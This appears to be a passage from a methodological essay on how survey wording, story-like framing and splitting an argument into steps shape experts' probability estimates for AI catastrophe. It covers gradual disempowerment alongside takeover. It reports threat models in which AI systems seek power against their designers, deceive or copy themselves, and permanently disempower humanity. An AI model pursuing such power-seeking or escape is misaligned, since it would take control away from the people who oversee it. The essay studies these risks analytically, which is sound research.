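Some researchers may have read the narrower question as "if humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction or disempowerment?" Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that humans fail to control advanced AI, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they fail. The correct answer to the survey's question is 5%, but this person might answer 10%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that forecasters made a similar substitution when they considered an invasion of Poland.

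A milder misreading is "if advanced AI exists, how likely is it that humans will fail to control it, with catastrophic results?" This would raise answers only from people who doubt that advanced AI will ever exist. If loss of control were the only route to catastrophe, the misreading would explain the whole gap if respondents gave, on average, about a 16% chance that advanced AI will never exist. If loss of control accounted for two thirds of the risk, that average would have to be about 44%, which is harder to believe for people who work on AI.

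The word "disempowerment" could also have contributed. Being unable to control AI is close in meaning to being disempowered by it, so the narrower question may seem to contain part of its own answer. People asked about "AI advances" may instead think mainly of extinction. Grace acknowledges in AI Impacts' FAQ that the two outcomes may bring different causes to mind, and that it is unclear which of them respondents had in mind.

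Nobody has tested these explanations. When AI Impacts designed the survey, it asked test respondents to explain how they understood the questions, and the same method could show how people read this pair. Even if a conditional reading is responsible, the published figure of 10% is too high as an estimate of the chance that humans lose control with catastrophic results.

### The form of the question

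Experts can correctly rate a broader catastrophe as more likely than a narrower one when they judge both. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts estimated the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Assuming rapid progress in AI by 2030, their median estimate was 10% for a catastrophe related to AI and 15% for one from any cause. But "any cause" obviously includes AI, so these questions were easier to answer consistently than the two from AI Impacts.

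Nearly all the AI Impacts respondents also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", on the assumption that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. In 2023 the average for "extremely bad" was 9%, well below the 16.2% that researchers gave to AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment. The 9% figure should have been at least as high as the other, because "extremely bad" is the broader category and assuming such machines can only make an AI catastrophe more likely.

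This gap of about 7 points is more than twice the gap between the two original wordings, and neither question includes a story. Support theory suggests that listing the good and neutral outcomes reminds people of ways to avoid catastrophe, while a question about extinction alone leaves those outcomes unstated. The extinction question also came at the end of the survey, after respondents had spent time thinking about AI's effects. But in 2022 the averages were 14% and 15.7%, a gap of less than 2 points, so the size of the effect varied considerably between surveys.

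Wording made an even greater difference to predictions of AI progress. The researchers as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the year was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the difference, but one possibility is that respondents had first considered when machines could replace surgeons, truck drivers and other specific workers, which may have made full automation seem further away.

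In another comparison, two groups of researchers forecast the same milestone, machines outperforming humans at every task. One group gave the year by which this would have a 50% chance of happening, and their combined forecast was 17 years away. The other group gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 or 40 years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years.

The largest effect of this kind comes from a 2023 report by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, about the gap between 5% and 1 in 20 million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were far lower in a group that first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The researchers changed both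 the examples and the answer format, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

Grace doubts that AI researchers say 5% when they mean something tiny. Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001%, but who felt they had to give a whole number, would round it to 0% or 1%. Also, if thinking about rare events lowered people's estimates so drastically, those who had thought most about AI's effects should give much lower numbers than everyone else. But in 2023 their median was 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about AI's effects. This is weak evidence, because worried people may spend more time thinking about the subject.

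Besides affecting how people round, examples could change which number seems reasonable. A researcher may have only a vague sense that an AI catastrophe is unlikely but possible, and 5% can seem a reasonable way to express that until they see how rare lightning deaths are. The graduates' answers show that a difference between two surveys with different formats is poor evidence that people prefer one kind of scenario, though they don't show that the low figures were more accurate. AI Impacts used the same answer format for both its extinction questions, so this problem doesn't affect the comparison between them.

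### Objections to the survey

Some researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey objected to its approach. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, argues that the questions promote the idea that AI threatens human existence. He declined to take part, and he doubts that most people who answer such surveys carefully analyze the risks. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, complains that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics. She also suspects that people keen to be heard were more likely to reply.

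Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 responded. Grace answers the concern about selective replies by noting that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI. Selective replies also can't easily explain the gap between the two wordings, because AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random to people who had already agreed to take part. Dietterich's complaint about careless answers is more relevant to that gap. The survey took about 16 minutes, and researchers might have avoided the inconsistency with more time to think.

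Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, criticises it for asking about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Naming a mechanism makes the question easier to analyse but may also raise the estimate. The version that gave an inability to control AI as the cause came closest to naming one, and it received the highest average estimate.

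### Does hearing about AI risk change people's estimates?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field reports that many AI experts know little about the main concepts of AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites this survey as evidence that experts disagree about the risk partly because some have encountered more of the safety arguments than others. It also describes two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool and gives catastrophe a low probability, and the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives catastrophe a high probability. A takeover story needs an agent, so people in the second camp may find such stories easier to believe. But people who already expect a catastrophe may also be more likely to seek out the safety arguments, and a one-time survey can't show which came first.

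*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after an event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. At the event, which lasted about an hour, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions from the audience.

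The audience answered the broad AI Impacts question, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this was the smallest possible increase, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

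| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had never heard the arguments before. The experts in the table called themselves experts, and only two changed their estimates.

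The pattern resembles Hirt and Markman's baseball study, in which knowledgeable fans were less affected by explaining a win. It doesn't show that expertise protects people from persuasive accounts, because those who knew the arguments well might have changed their minds years earlier. Their estimates before the event were similar to newcomers' estimates, which is some evidence against this, but newcomers who choose to attend such a talk are probably more worried than most. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion could have changed how people rated their earlier knowledge.

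The study had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they felt the setting called for it, or because they were answering the same question a second time. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author. Even if the event did change people's minds, they had heard arguments, objections and answers, so the study can't show whether a story had any effect of its own.

Experts and forecasters can remain far apart even after long debate. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes a tournament in which 170 experts and successful forecasters debated existential risks and could revise their estimates after each stage. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts still implied an annual risk of extinction from dangerous biotechnology 140 times as high as the forecasters'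 did.

Controlled experiments on messages about AI risk have involved members of the public. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, according to Neuroscience News. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines increased concern about catastrophic risks but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which worried people more overall.

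Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much concern various AI scenarios deserved, not how probable they were. They noted that a scenario might seem concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines described different dangers, so people could have reacted differently because of the dangers themselves rather than how dramatic the headlines were.

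*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by Katja Grace and Nathan Young, describes a series of informal polls of about 570 Americans that asked directly for probabilities. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven texts, including a control, and then estimated it again. Grace and Young call the work "small and scrappy" and found the results very confusing. The arguments made different claims, so even a clear difference in their effects would not have shown whether a plot changes people's estimates.

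### Story-likeness among AI experts

No published study appears to have randomly varied how much a catastrophe scenario reads like a story when asking AI experts to rate it. The AI Impacts surveys come closest. They randomly varied the wording of a question about catastrophe, but they added a general cause rather than a story.

Adding a motive or a turning point to a scenario also adds a claim, which a direct test would have to account for. If one group rated a takeover and another rated a gradual decline, their answers could differ because one scenario is actually more likely. Researchers could avoid this by giving the groups different scenarios to read and then asking everyone for the probability of the same broad outcome, such as humans permanently losing control to AI by any route. Random assignment would make the groups' prior beliefs similar, and using scenarios with equally detailed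 causes would help separate the effect of a plot from the effect of an explanation.

If experts' answers varied as widely as they did in 2023, such a study would need about 920 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Two groups of that size would be about two thirds as large as the 2023 survey.

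## Do experts give less probability to AI catastrophes without a plot?

AI Impacts asked one version of its question that named a cause of catastrophe and one that didn't, but neither told a story. Other surveys have asked experts about several kinds of AI catastrophe, including slow ones without a villain. The experts didn't clearly rate dramatic catastrophes as more likely, even though researchers have paid more attention to dramatic ones.

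### How a catastrophe could happen without a villain

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that an AI catastrophe probably won't involve a powerful, malicious system that takes its creators by surprise. The first part of his alternative, "going out with a whimper", involves AI systems that pursue easily measured goals. A police force, for example, wants less crime but can only count reported crime, and an AI system that works to improve the figures may end up discouraging people from reporting. If companies and governments rely on such systems for more and more decisions, their figures could keep improving while people lose influence over what really happens. In the second part, "going out with a bang", AI systems learn during training to expand their own influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns, which is much closer to a takeover scenario.

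Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that today's institutions need people. American workers receive about 60% of the country's GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. This dependence gives companies and governments a reason to serve people's interests, in addition to the pressure of votes and boycotts. If AI does most of the work, that reason disappears. People also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which speeds up the change. In a milder version, people remain well off, and economic growth hides how little they decide. In a harsher one, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford basic necessities.

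Kasirzadeh's example of accumulative risk is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Society survives all this until an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, distrust keeps governments from cooperating, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Kasirzadeh calls this a "perfect storm", a phrase popularized by a 2000 disaster film.

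The broadest version comes from Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*. They object that researchers look mainly for single events that could wipe out humanity, and propose a formula from the study of disasters:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger, such as a new virus. Vulnerability is a weakness that makes a society more likely to succumb, and exposure is how much the hazard and the weakness come into contact. A "boring apocalypse" arises mostly from vulnerability and exposure. For example, unemployment, automated cyberattacks and propaganda might make countries too distrustful to cooperate against other dangers, such as engineered diseases or climate change. If a disease then killed most of humanity, a survey respondent might not count it as an AI catastrophe.

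The table compares these accounts with a standard takeover scenario, such as the one in *AI 2027*, a detailed account of AI development published in 2025.

| | Takeover | Easy-to-measure goals | Gradual disempowerment | Perfect storm | Boring apocalypse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor with a motive | An AI system that seeks control | Nobody intends the outcome | Nobody intends the outcome | Attackers, but nobody plans the collapse | None needed |
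| Linked causes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, often indirect |
| Conflict | AI against humans | Little | Little | Riots and wars near the end | Optional |
| Turning point | An escape or attack | None | None | The cyberattack | Optional |
| Ending | Humans dead or powerless | Influence fades | Influence fades, perhaps followed by extinction | Collapse | Varies |

All five have linked causes, so the slow accounts do have an explanation, but they mostly lack a decisive moment and someone who intends the outcome. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents and no "single defining event".

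The perfect storm scenario has some plot, since its last stage is dramatic. The cyberattack helps Kasirzadeh explain how slow damage could end in a collapse, but it also gives the scenario a turning point. If experts found this scenario more believable than gradual disempowerment, the reason could be either the better explanation or the better plot.

### Why takeover has had more attention

A researcher may write only about takeover because it seems easier to study, while believing that a slow catastrophe is just as likely. What researchers discuss is therefore weak evidence about the probabilities they would give.

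Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Most treat AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities keep growing, and almost none consider the economic, political and material conditions that AI development depends on. Some describe a sudden loss of control. Bareis and colleagues attribute much of the debate's influence to its "highly emotional and dramatic plot that could end in a tragedy".

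The way Bareis and colleagues chose papers may have exaggerated this pattern. In September 2024, they searched two databases for papers that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", and for papers containing phrases such as "rogue AI". Someone writing about wage taxes and voters is less likely to use those words. They also searched four months before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper. They did not report how many papers described each kind of scenario, and they say they want the debate to shift towards the present conditions of AI. Their review therefore supports a general impression, not a ratio of takeover papers to others.

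Kulveit and colleagues, Kasirzadeh, and Liu and colleagues also complain that the literature concentrates on sudden events. They know the literature well, but each was introducing an alternative and had a reason to present it as neglected.

Fiction may be part of the explanation, as Bostrom supposed. Kasirzadeh traces the idea of machines dominating humanity to the novelist Samuel Butler, who raised it in 1863, before the mathematician Alan Turing did in 1950. This order fits the theory that scientists absorbed the idea from writers, but it also fits the simpler theory that the idea occurs to many people who think about powerful machines. In a paper included in the review by Bareis and colleagues, Singler argues that stories about an AI apocalypse affect how people see themselves and their future, but Singler is interpreting the stories, not measuring anyone's estimates. Researchers could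 be surveyed on how much science fiction they read and their probabilities compared, although keen readers may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

Fiction also includes slow catastrophes. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground and depend on a machine they no longer know how to repair. Forster gave the story a rebel and a final collapse, which suggests that a writer can base a plot on a gradual loss of control but may have to invent part of it.

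Real events can attract attention for the same reasons that films do. In 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A fierce public debate about human extinction followed. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball finds the reaction odd, because others had made the same claims for years in books and at summits. He suggests that the public was already uneasy about AI. The resignation also involved a named person, a motive and a confrontation, which an argument in a book usually lacks.

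### What safety researchers thought in 2020

The best evidence on probability comes from a survey that Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran in August 2020. They wrote to 135 researchers who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 responded. Respondents imagined that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely it was that each of these scenarios was responsible:

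- "Superintelligence": a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Influence-seeking AI: training accidentally teaches several AI systems to seek influence, and they eventually cause humans to lose all of theirs. This is Christiano's "bang".
- Easy-to-measure goals: AI systems pursue these instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence. This is Christiano's "whimper".
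- War: developments in AI worsen a war between humans, which causes the catastrophe.
- Misuse: people deliberately use AI to cause it.
- Other scenarios.

Respondents gave each of the five described scenarios a median probability between 10% and 12.5% (averages were between 15% and 18%) and "other scenarios" a median of 20% (average 25%). The scenario without a villain was therefore given about the same probability as either kind of takeover. Clarke and colleagues noted that "Superintelligence" had received far more scrutiny than the other scenarios, although these respondents didn't consider it much more likely.

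The result doesn't rule out a bias against plotless catastrophes, partly because the survey may have removed it. People tend to neglect possibilities that nobody describes, but in this survey the slow scenario had a name, a description and its own space for an answer. The same researchers might have given it much less weight if they had thought about AI catastrophe without a list.

The list could also have pushed the answers closer together. Someone with no idea which scenario is most likely might divide 100% equally among the six options, giving each about 17%. The averages for the five described scenarios were close to that. Respondents also reported low confidence, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6. If many of them started from an equal split and adjusted only a little, a preference for either kind of scenario would hardly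 show in the averages.

The list had two takeover scenarios and only one slow loss of influence. On average, the two takeovers together received at least 30%, about twice as much as the slow scenario. Respondents may have thought takeover was twice as likely, or listing it twice may have raised its total. The slow scenario's definition also makes the comparison harder. It excluded cases in which either takeover also occurred, which lowers its probability, but it required people to lose only "some influence", which raises it.

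With 75 respondents, the survey could also miss a moderate difference by chance. Judging from the spread of the answers, the difference between two averages has a margin of error of roughly five or six percentage points. Experts could therefore give the slow scenario a third less probability without the survey detecting it.

Individual respondents also disagreed strongly, even though the medians were similar. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the six options. Some researchers may underrate slow catastrophes because these lack a plot, while others may underrate takeovers because these sound like films. The two errors would partly cancel out in the medians.

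Clarke and colleagues also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. This could happen without any bias, because almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and the estimates are shares of one total, so taking a new scenario seriously means lowering the estimate for an old one. It may also be that a striking story drew respondents in and later lost some of its appeal.

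### Newer surveys of a wider range of experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025.

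For each risk they knew about, the experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe within five years. They did this once assuming that organizations and governments take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective ones. The table shows the average estimates for some of the risks.

| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and self-copying | 21.5% | 12% |
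| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI concentrating power in few hands | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition to develop AI quickly | 16.6% | 7% |

Experts thought a catastrophe from the concentration of power was about as likely as one from conflicting goals, which are central to most takeover scenarios. They thought that if governments and companies took practical measures, a catastrophe from inequality and unemployment (11%) would be slightly more likely than one from conflicting goals (9%). These differences are small, and different people rated each risk, but the estimates don't suggest that experts dismiss social and economic dangers.

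However, the study counted more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is a much lower bar than permanent loss of human control. Mass unemployment could easily cost that much and still leave people in charge of their future. The categories also don't specify how a catastrophe would happen. AI could concentrate power slowly through markets or suddenly through a coup, and an expert might have had either in mind.

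Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine a catastrophe from a security threat than from a gradual social or economic change. If so, the study somewhat underestimates the slow risks. Overreliance on AI may be an example. It ranked eighth of the 24 risks when experts chose their three greatest concerns, but only twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have considered something the severity scale missed, or that risks outside their own fields stood out to them. Experts could also worry about people losing their skills but find it hard to connect that loss with a million deaths by 2030. A low severity rating would then be reasonable, because the question covered only five years and the most serious effects could take decades.

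Other recent surveys suggest that slow dangers are now familiar. The main concerns of 350 experts surveyed by CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, included labour-market disruption, democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over their regulators. But experts can be concerned about a danger without thinking it probable, and none of these dangers has to end in an existential catastrophe.

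Some surveys exclude plotless catastrophes by definition. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute counted only mass deaths as a global catastrophe, so a world in which people lived comfortably but could no longer influence their governments wouldn't qualify. The institute did ask separately about the chance that large economies would slide into authoritarianism. But its headline figure for AI catastrophe leaves out gradual disempowerment, so it doesn't show how likely forecasters think that outcome is.

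### Can a strong plot make a scenario less believable?

Perhaps experts distrust a scenario when it reminds them of a film. They would then find slow scenarios more credible, which is the opposite of what Bostrom predicted.

Some experts clearly react this way. In the survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field asked 111 AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the idea that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another named the belief that the risk comes from rogue AI instead of slowly accumulating harms to society. Field suspects that many experts know mainly a cartoon version of the danger, such as the *Terminator* films. But Field published only a selection of the answers, so they don't show how common these reactions are.

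The same survey came close to testing the effect of a dramatic account. Each expert read one of four texts, chosen at random:

- an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the difficulty of giving AI the right goals
- a warning by the technologist Bill Joy that concentrated on other technologies
- a vivid, emotional scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner
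- a news article about AI that mentioned no existential risk, for comparison

The experts rated their agreement with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" before and after reading the texts. Their concern rose slightly, but the change could have been due to chance, and Field found no significant difference between the texts. The experts rated Russell's excerpt as the most convincing. One reader complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

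This is weak evidence that vivid scenarios don't persuade experts more than other arguments do. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, about 22 for each text. With groups that small, the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a text's effect only if the text shifted the average by about one point on the five-point scale. The texts also made different arguments, none presented a gradual catastrophe, and Field asked for agreement rather than probabilities.

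Ball argues more fully for distrusting the takeover story, saying that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. According to Ball, the industry presents its products as the work of geniuses and therefore as uniquely dangerous. Ball therefore wants critics to challenge this framing instead of arguing over probabilities.

The source of a belief doesn't determine whether it is true. Hollywood released two films in 1998 about objects from space threatening the Earth, and the films had no effect on the risk of an impact. People should discount the familiarity that films give to AI takeover, but it would also be an error to give a scenario less probability than the other evidence supports because it resembles a film. Ball's explanation also has identifiable actors with a motive, since it describes technology companies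 exploiting the public for their own benefit. A person who rejects a dramatic story about machines can still be drawn to this one about the people who build them.

Both reactions may be common, but in different groups. People who find takeover stories ridiculous are less likely to choose a career in AI safety, so a survey of safety researchers would include few of them. Field's sample was mostly academics who work on AI, and 43% of the whole sample agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who agreed may dislike the plot or find the arguments weak.

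### Good reasons to think a slow catastrophe less likely

An expert who gives a gradual catastrophe a low probability may be right to do so. People have more time to notice a slow decline and correct it. Suppose they have a 30% chance of reversing it in any decade. The chance that they fail four times in a row is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 24%

But their chances may shrink as they depend more on AI. If they fall from 30% to 20%, then 10%, then zero, the result is:

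0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 50%

Christiano gave a reason to expect something like this in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. In his scenario, humans have handed their work to 100 billion AI workers and have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect growing economic power to weaken political resistance, which could leave people unable to use any extra time they had.

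The Delphi study provides a rough check on whether experts think slow dangers are easier to correct. Practical measures lowered the estimated probability of catastrophe by 44% for dangerous capabilities and about 47% for conflicting goals. The reduction was 58% for competition between developers but only 39% for the concentration of power. The experts evidently didn't assume that every structural problem is easier to fix, although the estimates are too uncertain for a firm ranking.

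An expert could also give gradual disempowerment a lower probability without neglecting it, because a faster catastrophe could happen first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers it the default outcome "if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first". If gradual disempowerment had a 25% chance of happening in a world where no takeover was possible, a 20% chance that a takeover comes first would reduce that to 80% of 25%, or 20%.

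Societies also recover from disasters. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is so closely connected that one collapse could spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This is a good reason to expect wider damage, but it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent, which an existential catastrophe requires.

Jedlička doubts the slow scenarios because people respond to what they expect. Customers who believe that their bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, fear of powerful AI could set off major social conflict before such AI exists. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity" and expects it to change history in ways that the slow scenarios leave out. Jedlička's version also has more actors, conflict and turning points. A reader who finds it more believable may have learned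 from history, which contains plenty of conflict, or may just prefer an account with a plot.

On the other hand, gradual disempowerment requires less of the technology than takeover does. No AI system has to have a hidden aim, and Mowshowitz expects gradual disempowerment even if developers get AI to do what its users want. An expert who thinks developers can do this should lower their estimate for takeover more than for gradual disempowerment. Experts could therefore be biased even if they give both scenarios the same probability, and a difference between the probabilities isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

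### An experiment that could settle the question

To test whether the plot itself affects experts' judgments, researchers would have to present the same catastrophe as both a report and a story. They could start with two lists of six developments, one ending in a takeover and the other in a gradual loss of control, and write both versions for each list. The versions would match in length, causes and concreteness of detail. The report would cover the developments by topic. The story would follow one person, such as an engineer or a mayor, through them in order, and build up to the moment when that person realises what has happened. The text would make clear that the person is only an illustration, so the story would add no claim about the future.

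Each expert would read one of the four texts, chosen at random. They would then see the plain list of six developments and estimate the probability that all six will happen by 2100. Everyone who read about the takeover would therefore judge the same claim, whichever version they had read, and so would everyone who read about the gradual loss of control. Afterwards, the experts would divide 100% among takeover, gradual loss of control, any other AI catastrophe and no AI catastrophe. This would show whether a higher estimate for one catastrophe came with a lower estimate for the other.

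The researchers should first have other readers rate how much each text resembles a story, how easy it is to picture and how clear it is. If the story were also much easier to picture than the report, the experiment would repeat the mistake of changing several things at once.

The rival explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Takeover told as a story | Gradual loss of control told as a story |
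|---|---|---|
| Experts favour good stories | Higher estimate than for the report | Higher estimate than for the report |
| Experts distrust anything like science fiction | Lower estimate | Little change |
| Experts underrate only what lacks a plot | Little change | Higher estimate |
| Experts judge only the content | No change | No change |

The last two columns should be read together, because a plot might raise the probability experts give to one catastrophe and lower it for the other. If answers varied as much as they did in the AI Impacts survey, detecting an overall effect of three percentage points would still take about 920 people for each way of telling, or 460 per text. Detecting a three-point difference between the effects on the two catastrophes would take about 1,840 people per text, or about 7,400 in total, far more than the AI Impacts survey had.

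Researchers would need fewer people if they also asked for estimates before the reading, since much of the variation comes from opinions that experts already hold. If the estimates before and after had a correlation of 0.8, about 2,650 people would be enough to compare the two effects. But someone who has just given a number may repeat it to seem consistent, which would hide the effect of the text. Asking for the first estimate several weeks earlier would reduce that problem, though some experts wouldn't come back for the second.

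## Does splitting an AI catastrophe into steps remove the bias or reverse it?

Forecasters who suspect that a scenario persuades them only because it makes a good story don't have to wait for such an experiment. The usual remedy is to break the scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

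The formula is exact, so any error must come from the estimates or the choice of steps. It also makes the conjunction rule hard to forget, because every uncertain step visibly lowers the total. But people who have applied it to AI disagree about whether it corrects an overestimate of the risk or causes an underestimate.

### Six steps to disempowerment

Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to estimate the chance that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power against their designers' intentions and permanently disempower humanity. The table shows his original 2021 probability for each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones are true.

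| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
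| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which of them he had changed his mind about.

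He warned that the numbers were unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, partly "depending on my mood".

The premises have hardly any plot, with no named company, hidden scheme or final battle. Even so, Carlsmith felt that the whole picture was "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discusses AI risk with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He tried to adjust his estimates for both doubts. Splitting the argument into steps can't remove this kind of social influence, because the same person estimates every step.

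### The multiple-stage fallacy

Small changes at each step have a large effect on the result, as the table shows.

| Probability of each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 70% | 34% | 12% | 3% |

Someone who should say 90% at each of six steps, but cautiously says 80%, halves the final probability. Over ten steps, the same caution cuts it by more than two thirds.

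Yudkowsky called this kind of reasoning the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example was an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which makes about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets put his chance of passing the other two at 74%, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's figures.

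Yudkowsky identified three errors in such forecasts. The first is failing to update on the earlier steps. A forecaster has to imagine that Trump has already won four times, and people find it hard to change their minds as much when they imagine those wins as they would if they saw them happen.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of being strong and an 80% chance of being weak. A strong candidate passes each stage 90% of the time, and a weak one passes 40% of the time. The chance of passing the first stage is 50%, as in Silver's forecast. But the chance of passing all six is 11%, because a candidate who keeps winning is probably strong. After four wins, the chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to Trump's odds in the markets.

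The second error is leaving out other routes to the same outcome that don't require all of the listed steps. The third is a reluctance to give any step a very high probability, which lets a sceptic make almost anything look unlikely by listing more steps. People who have read about the dangers of overconfidence may be especially reluctant to give high probabilities.

Silver's low starting figure may still have been reasonable. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump's nomination surprised many people, and says the likelier mistake was giving each of the last two stages 50%. One surprising election is also weak evidence that the method usually fails, because Yudkowsky chose the example after most of the result was known.

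Yudkowsky had offered Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as an especially bad case. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) and in a note added to Yudkowsky's post that his probabilities did assume success at the earlier steps, and that other routes seemed much less likely. He wanted more examples of the method helping or misleading people before anyone called it a fallacy. According to a comment quoted in the same discussion, the best forecasters in one large tournament used the method all the time.

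Carlsmith had anticipated all three objections. He accepted that his estimate left out some routes, and that he might have treated the premises as less connected than they are. But he replied that an argument with few premises can hide how many things must happen for the catastrophe to occur. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that he didn't see giving up the method as a solution.

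He also rewrote the argument with three premises. The last combines the damage, the disempowerment and the catastrophe in a single step, which he gave a probability of 20%. A reader who saw only that step might give it 50% without noticing that power-seeking systems must first do enormous damage, then defeat every attempt to stop them.

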